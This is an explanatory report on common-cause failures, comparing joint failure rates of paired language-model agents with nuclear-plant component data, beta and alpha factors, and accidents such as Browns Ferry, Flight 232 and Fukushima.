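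The first agent always ran mistral-small-24b. The second ran the same model in 6,000 missions, ministral-8b from the same vendor in another 6,000, and gemma-3-12b-it from a different vendor in the rest.

| Second agent | Second agent fails | Both fail | Both would fail if independent | Both fail, as a share of missions with any failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mistral-small-24b | 37.2% | 36.3% | 14.6% | 90.0% |
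| ministral-8b | 50.8% | 38.2% | 19.9% | 73.6% |
| gemma-3-12b-it | 36.9% | 33.1% | 14.0% | 79.5% |

With the same model in both roles, at least one agent failed on 2,418 missions, and both failed on 2,177 of those (90.0%). The agents nearly always succeeded or failed together, so the difficulty of the missions varied almost as much as it could. The researchers also used a low temperature of 0.2, which limits the randomness in a model's answers and leaves two copies of it little room to differ.

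Ministral-8b misleadingly looks like the best partner in the last column because it is a weaker model that failed alone on 757 missions. Those failures lower the percentage without making the model any better at avoiding the first agent's failures. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore prefer the odds ratio, which compares the second agent's odds of failing when the first has failed with its odds when the first has succeeded. A value of 1 would mean independence. The odds ratio was about 780 with the same model, 130 with ministral-8b and 110 with gemma-3-12b-it.

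Changing the model significantly reduced the association, both in this arrangement of the agents and in two others. Once the models differed, changing the vendor had no consistent effect. The researchers had predicted before the experiment that it would, and report this as a null result. However, each condition used only one pair of models, so the experiment shows little about vendors in general.

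The benefit of changing the model is also smaller than the odds ratios suggest. Both agents had to succeed in these missions, but the counts can also be used to calculate how often a redundant pair, which needs only one success, would have failed. Adding a second copy of mistral-small-24b would have reduced the failure rate from 39.4% to 36.3%. In the missions with gemma-3-12b-it, adding that model would have reduced the rate from 37.9% to 33.1%, compared with 14.0% if the failures had been independent. Using a different vendor's model would therefore have achieved only about a fifth of the reduction expected under independence.

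### Shared weaknesses and mistakes passed on

Some of these joint failures probably came from the first agent's mistakes rather than from shared weaknesses. The second agent receives the first one's work, so a mistake in it can make the second fail too. A smaller test with a stronger first agent suggests that this happened often. As the second agent, mistral-small-24b failed on 5.9% of 1,901 missions when it followed grok-4.5, compared with 37.2% when it followed another copy of itself. The published figures imply that grok-4.5 failed on 33 missions and that the second agent failed on all of them. If the two agents failed independently, they would be expected to fail together on about two missions.

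Eckhardt and Lee's formula does not cover mistakes passed on in this way, because it assumes that two programs fail independently on any given input. The first agent's output can change the second agent's chance of failing even when the mission is fixed. Keeping the agents apart would prevent this, but it would not help with missions that are difficult for both.

In the other arrangements, the agents worked on the same mission without seeing each other's output. Two copies of mistral-small-24b still failed together on about 83% of the missions on which at least one failed. This is a better measure of shared weaknesses than the 90.0%, although Bhardwaj and colleagues class these smaller tests as secondary to their main experiment.

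In the three-agent arrangement, two agents always ran mistral-small-24b while the third agent's model changed. The unchanged pair served as a check, because any other difference between conditions, such as the mix of tasks, should have changed the association between them. None of the 15 comparisons showed a significant change in that association.

Bhardwaj and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by Hammond and co-authors that lists correlated failure among agents with the same base model as a known concern. They also describe a 2026 study in which Huang and co-authors found that agents from one model family share blind spots. In another 2026 study, McDonnell and co-authors found that joint errors were 3.5 times as frequent as they would be if the agents failed independently, but these agents used older machine-learning methods on data about network intrusions and hospital readmissions. Different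 learning methods can have trouble with the same cases, as different programmers can.

The language models in the main experiment were small and failed on more than a third of the missions, so the experiment's percentages should not be applied to the best current models. The experiment also provides no information about dependence between failures that occur once in a million missions.

### Components with formal proofs

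Formal verification would have caught the faults that Knight and Leveson describe. A program that handles only one of the two ways three points can lie on a line violates its specification, so a proof of correctness would fail. If two programs provably meet a correct specification on every input, neither has such faults, so the 36-fold excess of joint failures does not apply to them.

The specification itself can still be wrong. Suppose it demands the wrong response on a fraction p of inputs. Every program that meets it will then fail on exactly those inputs, so the difficulty is 1 there and 0 everywhere else. The variance is p(1 − p), and Eckhardt and Lee's formula gives

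P(both fail) = p² + p(1 − p) = p

If two programs are proved correct against the same wrong specification, both fail wherever the specification is wrong. Their probability of failing together from this error is then at the Fréchet upper limit, so the second program adds no protection against it, however different its code is. Knight and Leveson's experiment cannot show how common specification errors are, because they had corrected their specification beforehand.

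Multiplying the failure probabilities of components with random behaviour requires a guarantee that holds on every input, as in the proof rules for automata. A contract that limits only the average failure probability leaves unknown how much difficulty varies between inputs, and the experiments with programs and language models showed that this variation can account for most of the joint failures.

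Butler and Finelli's argument applies only to testing, so a proof can still establish a joint failure probability of 10⁻⁹ within a model. But whoever builds the model has to justify the claim that the components' random failures are independent once the state is fixed.

Because agents can pass mistakes to each other, a contract that uses a failure rate measured while an agent worked alone has to assume that the agent works alone. To use the agent in a team, the verifier needs either a guarantee that holds whatever the agent's teammates do, or a model of the messages through which they influence it.

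## Operating records of common-cause failures

Engineers rely mostly on decades of operating records to learn how often equipment such as a nuclear plant's emergency pumps fails together. They can't start the pumps a million times, the way researchers can run a program on a million inputs. Nuclear regulators keep some of the largest collections of these records, because a reactor's safety depends on several pumps, valves and generators not failing at once.

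### What the records count

In operating records, not every failure from a shared cause counts as a common-cause failure. Ma and Kvarfordt (2022), in *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update*, list four conditions that an event must meet to enter the database of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC):

- Two or more components fail or degrade in the same system of the same plant.
- They do so close enough together to put the safety function in doubt.
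- The failures have one shared cause, and something such as a common design or maintenance routine exposes the rest of the group to it.
- The cause is not the failure of equipment outside the components' own boundaries.

The fourth condition rules out the failure of a shared power supply, for example, which the analyst should already have drawn as a separate event in the fault tree. The database is meant for causes that the tree does not show, such as a mistake in the calibration procedure used for both pumps.

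A common-cause failure also differs from a cascade, in which one component's failure makes another fail. If one of two pumps stops, the other may overheat under the extra load. In *Modeling of Multiple Sequential Failures During Testing, Maintenance and Calibration*, Samanta and Mitra (1981) argued that technicians' mistakes need their own model because technicians work through components in order. Someone who leaves the first of three valves closed after a test may do the same with the other two, but a mistake at the third valve cannot affect the first two. They found that mistakes of this kind were the main reason many reactor safety systems were unavailable. During the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, operators took eight minutes to notice that the valves on both emergency feedwater lines were closed.

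### A middle value between two limits

In the early 1970s, a US government team under Norman Rasmussen and Saul Levine needed the probabilities of joint failures to estimate the risk of a meltdown, but hardly any data on such failures existed. Their report, the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, 1975), became the model for later risk assessments of nuclear plants.

As Samanta and Mitra explain, the team began with two limits for a pair of components that each fail with probability p: the independent product p² and the upper Fréchet limit p. For failures that seemed loosely coupled, the team took the geometric mean of the two:

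√(p² × p) = p^1.5

With p = 0.001, this gives 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. The team justified the choice by assuming a lognormal distribution between the limits and using its median.

The method was attractive because it needs no data on joint failures. But Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the choice of the geometric mean arbitrary and objected that the lower limit was often absurdly low, which pulls the estimate down. The formula implies that when one component has failed, the other fails with probability √p, which is 3% for p = 10⁻³ but only 0.1% for p = 10⁻⁶. There is no reason why a flood or a wrong procedure should become less likely to disable both components just because each has become more reliable.

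Using a normal distribution between the same limits would have raised the median about 16-fold, to 5 × 10⁻⁴, halfway between the limits. Samanta and Mitra tried six distributions and counted the spread of the results as a further source of uncertainty.

The NRC's *Failure Data* (1975), an appendix to the study, states that results accurate to about an order of magnitude are enough for risk assessment. The geometric mean can be less accurate than that. For p = 0.001, the two limits differ by a factor of 1,000, so their geometric mean could be about 32 times too high or too low.

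In a television interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis said his group had no reason to think the study's risk figures were too high or too low, but was sure that the study "greatly understated the uncertainty". Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* defended the study but conceded that its average risk was probably 12 times too high and its error bars 13 times too small. According to the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), the Commission disavowed the executive summary, and it took a major reactor accident to restore the study's standing.

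### The beta factor

Karl Fleming, an engineer at Gulf General Atomic, proposed a model that uses data on joint failures. It divides each component's failures into independent ones and shared ones, and assumes that a shared failure disables every component in the group. The beta factor β is the shared fraction. If each of two channels fails with probability q, then

P(both fail) ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)²

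If q = 10⁻³ and β = 0.05, the shared part is 5 × 10⁻⁵ and the independent part is 0.00095², or about 9 × 10⁻⁷, so both channels fail with probability 5.1 × 10⁻⁵. An engineer who multiplied the two probabilities would get 10⁻⁶, about 50 times too low.

A third channel changes only the independent part, which becomes 0.00095³, or less than 10⁻⁹. The total falls from 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ to 5.0 × 10⁻⁵, and adding more channels cannot bring it below that. In this model, redundancy can reduce the failure probability by a factor of at most 1/β, which is 20 here.

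Samanta and Mitra describe an early attempt by Fleming and Raabe to measure β. For six quite different types of component, the values clustered between 0.1 and 0.2. Fleming and Raabe suggested that β might be more fundamental than the rate of shared failures, in which case engineers could apply it to new equipment. Apostolakis rejected this inference, and Edwards and Watson argued that nobody had shown shared and independent failures to be similar enough in nature for their ratio to mean much.

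The objection matters when components improve. If a manufacturer eliminates half of a pump's independent failures and leaves the shared causes unchanged, the pumps fail together as often as before, but β nearly doubles. An analyst who multiplied the old β by the new, lower q would report a drop in joint failures that had not happened.

### Alpha factors

The beta-factor model also treats every shared failure as total, although a shared cause may disable two pumps out of three. Its successors have a separate parameter for each number of failed components. According to Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors*, analysts of US nuclear plants mostly use either the multiple Greek letter model or the alpha-factor model. In the alpha-factor model, for a group of m components,

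αₖ = nₖ / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ)

where nₖ is the number of failure events that disabled exactly k components.

For a pair of components, the alpha factor α₂ is the share of failure events that disable both, while the beta factor β is the share of component failures that occur in such events. The NRC's generic value of α₂ for a pair is 0.0205, so out of 10,000 failure events, 205 disable both components and 9,795 disable one. Those events produce 10,205 component failures, of which 410 are shared, so β is about 0.04.

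For groups of three and four, the generic shares of events that disable the whole group are 0.47% and 0.25%. The table converts them in the same way and compares the methods for components that each fail with probability 10⁻³:

| Redundant components | Independence | WASH-1400's geometric mean | β = 0.05 | Generic alpha factors | Marginals alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.1 × 10⁻⁵ | at most 10⁻³ |
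| 3 | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁶ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | at most 10⁻³ |
| 4 | 10⁻¹² | 3.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | at most 10⁻³ |

For a pair, the three methods that allow for shared causes agree to within a factor of two, so WASH-1400's guess was reasonable at this level of reliability. For four components, the geometric mean is about 300 times lower than the alpha-factor estimate. With the alpha factors, adding a third component makes total failure about three times less likely, and adding a fourth reduces its probability by a further factor of only 1.4.

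### How the NRC estimates the factors

Staff at Idaho National Laboratory search plant operators' event reports and an industry database of equipment failures for events that meet the four conditions. Many events are unclear because components may have degraded without failing or may have failed some time apart. The analysts divide each unclear event among several outcomes. For example, three degraded components might count as 0.81 of a single failure, 0.18 of a double failure and 0.01 of a triple failure. The factors therefore depend partly on judgement.

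These estimates also rest partly on a prior distribution, which describes what analysts expect before they look at a particular component. The NRC derives its generic prior from many component types and updates it with the record of each type. For motor-driven pumps that failed to start between 2006 and 2020, Ma and Kvarfordt counted four common-cause events and about 340 independent failures. The resulting α₂ for a pair of pumps is 0.011, with a 90% interval from 0.0017 to 0.026. The upper end corresponds to a beta factor of about 0.05.

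Some components have almost no failure data with which to update the prior. Only five US plants have two or more turbine-driven pumps for auxiliary feedwater, and none of these pumps failed to start in those 15 years, so their α₂ of 0.0205 is the generic prior. An earlier version of the estimate included plants with only one such pump, where a common-cause failure of two is impossible. The 60 independent failures at those plants had lowered α₂ to 0.0057. Excluding them raised the estimate 3.6-fold, to 0.0205.

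The factors differ widely between components and causes. The largest α₂, 0.15, is for extreme conditions that clog the moving screens filtering a plant's cooling water. Debris reaches all the screens at once. For motor-driven pumps that fail to start, Ma and colleagues give an α₂ of 0.011 overall and 0.035 for failures with an environmental cause. An engineer who knows that the first pump failed from an environmental cause should therefore expect the second to fail about three times as often as the overall factor would imply.

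Common-cause events in US plants have become much rarer. Ma and Kvarfordt counted 164 from 1997 to 2001, or about 33 a year, and 13 from 2017 to 2020, or about three a year. Only two of those 13 were complete, meaning that every component in the group failed fully and at the same time. The decline is good for safety, but Ma and colleagues consider it one of the biggest problems for future estimates. The next update is to use data from 2011 to 2025. Data have always been too scarce to test the estimation methods properly, so an older NRC report compared estimators on simulated failures instead.

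### Pooling records across countries

A single country often has too few records of common-cause failures, so nuclear authorities in several countries began pooling theirs in 1994. Their International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) operates under the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency. It now has nine members, which operate 202 reactors, about 48% of the world's total. Chatri, Azhar and colleagues published the latest counts in July 2026 in *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project*.

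| Component | Events | Complete failures | Group-years | Group-years per complete failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifugal pumps | 460 | 48 | 40,242 | 840 |
| Diesel generators | 394 | 36 | 7,259 | 200 |
| Motor-operated valves | 200 | 10 | 32,497 | 3,200 |
| Digital control systems | 10 | 5 | 59 | 12 |
| All types | 2,197 | 173 | 209,430 | 1,200 |

In most of the 2,197 events, some components were only degraded. The complete failures came mainly from human actions in design and operation, not from manufacturing defects. The project's analysts reviewed 142 events linked to weak safety culture and most often found poor work planning. The same staff usually carry out the same procedure on every component in a group, so one bad procedure can disable the whole group.

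Pooling makes the sample larger but also more mixed. Plants differ in design, maintenance and regulation, and a minor fault that one country records may not be reportable in another. When the ICDE members estimated factors for diesel generators and centrifugal pumps, they had to discard some of the data as inapplicable, and some of the remaining sets were still significantly inhomogeneous. The estimates were close to other published values, which is reassuring for typical equipment, but an average over hundreds of groups is not a certified bound for a particular pair of generators.

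### Three accidents

In March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks around electrical cables, and the foam seal caught fire. The fire burned for about seven hours and damaged some 1,600 cables. One reactor lost all of its emergency core-cooling systems, and operators had to use pumps meant for other purposes to keep the core covered with water. Each emergency system had its own pumps, but the cables for the different systems ran close together. A contract for each pump would have assumed that the pump received power and control signals, and a single fire made that assumption false for all the emergency pumps.

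The draft of WASH-1400 had appeared the year before. According to the NRC's *Analysis of Comments on the Draft WASH-1400 Report* (1975), the team had considered large electrical fires but had not quantified them. It added a calculation after Browns Ferry and found that fires did not significantly change the total risk. The estimated probability of a core melt fell slightly in the final report, from 6 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, because the team had corrected some minor errors.

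The DC-10 flown as United Airlines Flight 232 had three hydraulic systems, any one of which could move enough control surfaces to fly the aircraft. In July 1989, a fan disk in its tail engine broke apart, and the damage drained all three systems. The crew steered with the thrust of the two remaining engines and crash-landed at Sioux City, Iowa, where 184 of the 296 people on board survived. The manufacturer had considered the loss of all three systems so unlikely that pilots had no procedure for it. Analyzing each system separately could have covered leaks and pump failures but would not have shown that lines from all three ran through the tail, within reach of fragments from the same engine.

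At Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power to the plant's six reactors, and the emergency diesel generators started as intended. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the site, which its owner had prepared for waves of about 6 metres. Only one of the 13 generators could still supply power, and three reactors melted down. Most of the generators were in basements and depended on seawater for cooling. Two air-cooled generators in another building stayed dry, but their switchgear, in that building's basement, flooded. A contract guaranteeing power on a dry site would have been true of every generator, but it would not have applied once the site flooded.

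A beta factor from operating records would not have exposed these weaknesses. Under the fourth condition of the NRC database, it does not count as a common-cause failure if pumps stop because a fire destroyed cables elsewhere. A similar database for aircraft would leave out Flight 232, since the engine was not part of the hydraulic systems. Analysts are supposed to include such connections in the fault tree, and beta factors cover only the dependence that remains. If analysts miss a connection, it may be left out of both the fault tree and the beta factor.

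The ICDE has begun to collect events in which one cause disables components of different types. It has collected nine so far, mostly involving electrical power, diesel generators or connected pipes. Chatri and colleagues expect such failures to have a large effect on risk estimates, because they can disable several safety functions at once.

### What the records cannot show

Causes that have not yet produced a failure are missing from the data. If a certain kind of shared failure had never occurred in the ICDE's 209,430 group-years, we could conclude with 95% confidence that its average rate across all the plants in the record was below about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ per group-year. This limit is of little use for estimating the rate at a particular plant on a coast with large tsunamis, where it may be far higher than average.

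New technology may also fail in new ways. According to an NRC method for analysing computer-based protection systems, engineers could usually assume that shared failures in older analogue systems came from slow processes such as corrosion. Inspectors have a chance to find the first corroded part before the rest fail. Identical copies of a program contain the same faults from the start and can all fail at the same moment on the same input.

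The ICDE's ten digital events include five complete failures in 59 group-years, about 100 times the rate for all components combined. The sample is far too small for this ratio to be reliable, and ICDE members plan to use the events for qualitative lessons. The NRC's *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability*, published in June 2026, recommends adding digital failures to the agency's regular data collection, which would have to happen before anyone could routinely estimate their common-cause factors.

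Measurements on software and AI agents do not support applying the common-cause factors for pumps to them. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, the chance that a second program failed when the first did averaged about 2%, close to the figure for pumps, but it ranged from 0 to 100% across pairs of programs. For two copies of a language-model agent working in sequence, it was 92%, so using β = 0.05 would understate the probability that both fail by a factor of about 18.

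### The engineers' reply

Engineers can lower β by putting redundant components in separate rooms, buying them from different manufacturers, and having different people maintain them at different times. After the Browns Ferry fire, the NRC required fire barriers or distance between the cables of redundant safety systems. After Flight 232, DC-10s received a valve that stops one hydraulic system from draining completely when a line in the tail breaks.

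The record supports this reply. The generic α₂ for a pair fell from 0.04 in data from 1991 to 2005 to 0.02 in data from 1997 to 2015. Because α₂ is a ratio, shared failures became rarer even relative to independent ones. The data cannot prove which defences were responsible, but Ma and Kvarfordt report which ones could have prevented the recorded events. Better maintenance ranks first, and diversity and closer monitoring are also near the top.

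Each defence works only against some causes. The air-cooled generators at Fukushima did not need seawater, but they could not supply power once their switchgear had flooded. Samanta and Mitra concluded that it is often better to make individual components more reliable, or to arrange them differently, than to try to reduce the dependence between them. In the beta-factor model the joint failure probability is roughly βq, so halving q helps as much as halving β, provided the improvement also removes shared failures.

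Lowering β is also much easier than proving that it is very low. With q = 10⁻³, reducing β from 0.05 to 0.01 lowers the probability of a double failure from 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. β has to be about 0.001 to bring that probability within a factor of two of the figure for independent failures. Showing at 95% confidence that fewer than one failure event in 1,000 is shared takes about 3,000 events with no shared failure among them. All the motor-driven pumps in US nuclear plants produced about 340 failures to start in 15 years. At that rate, 3,000 events would take more than 130 years to collect, and four of the events recorded in those 15 years were shared.
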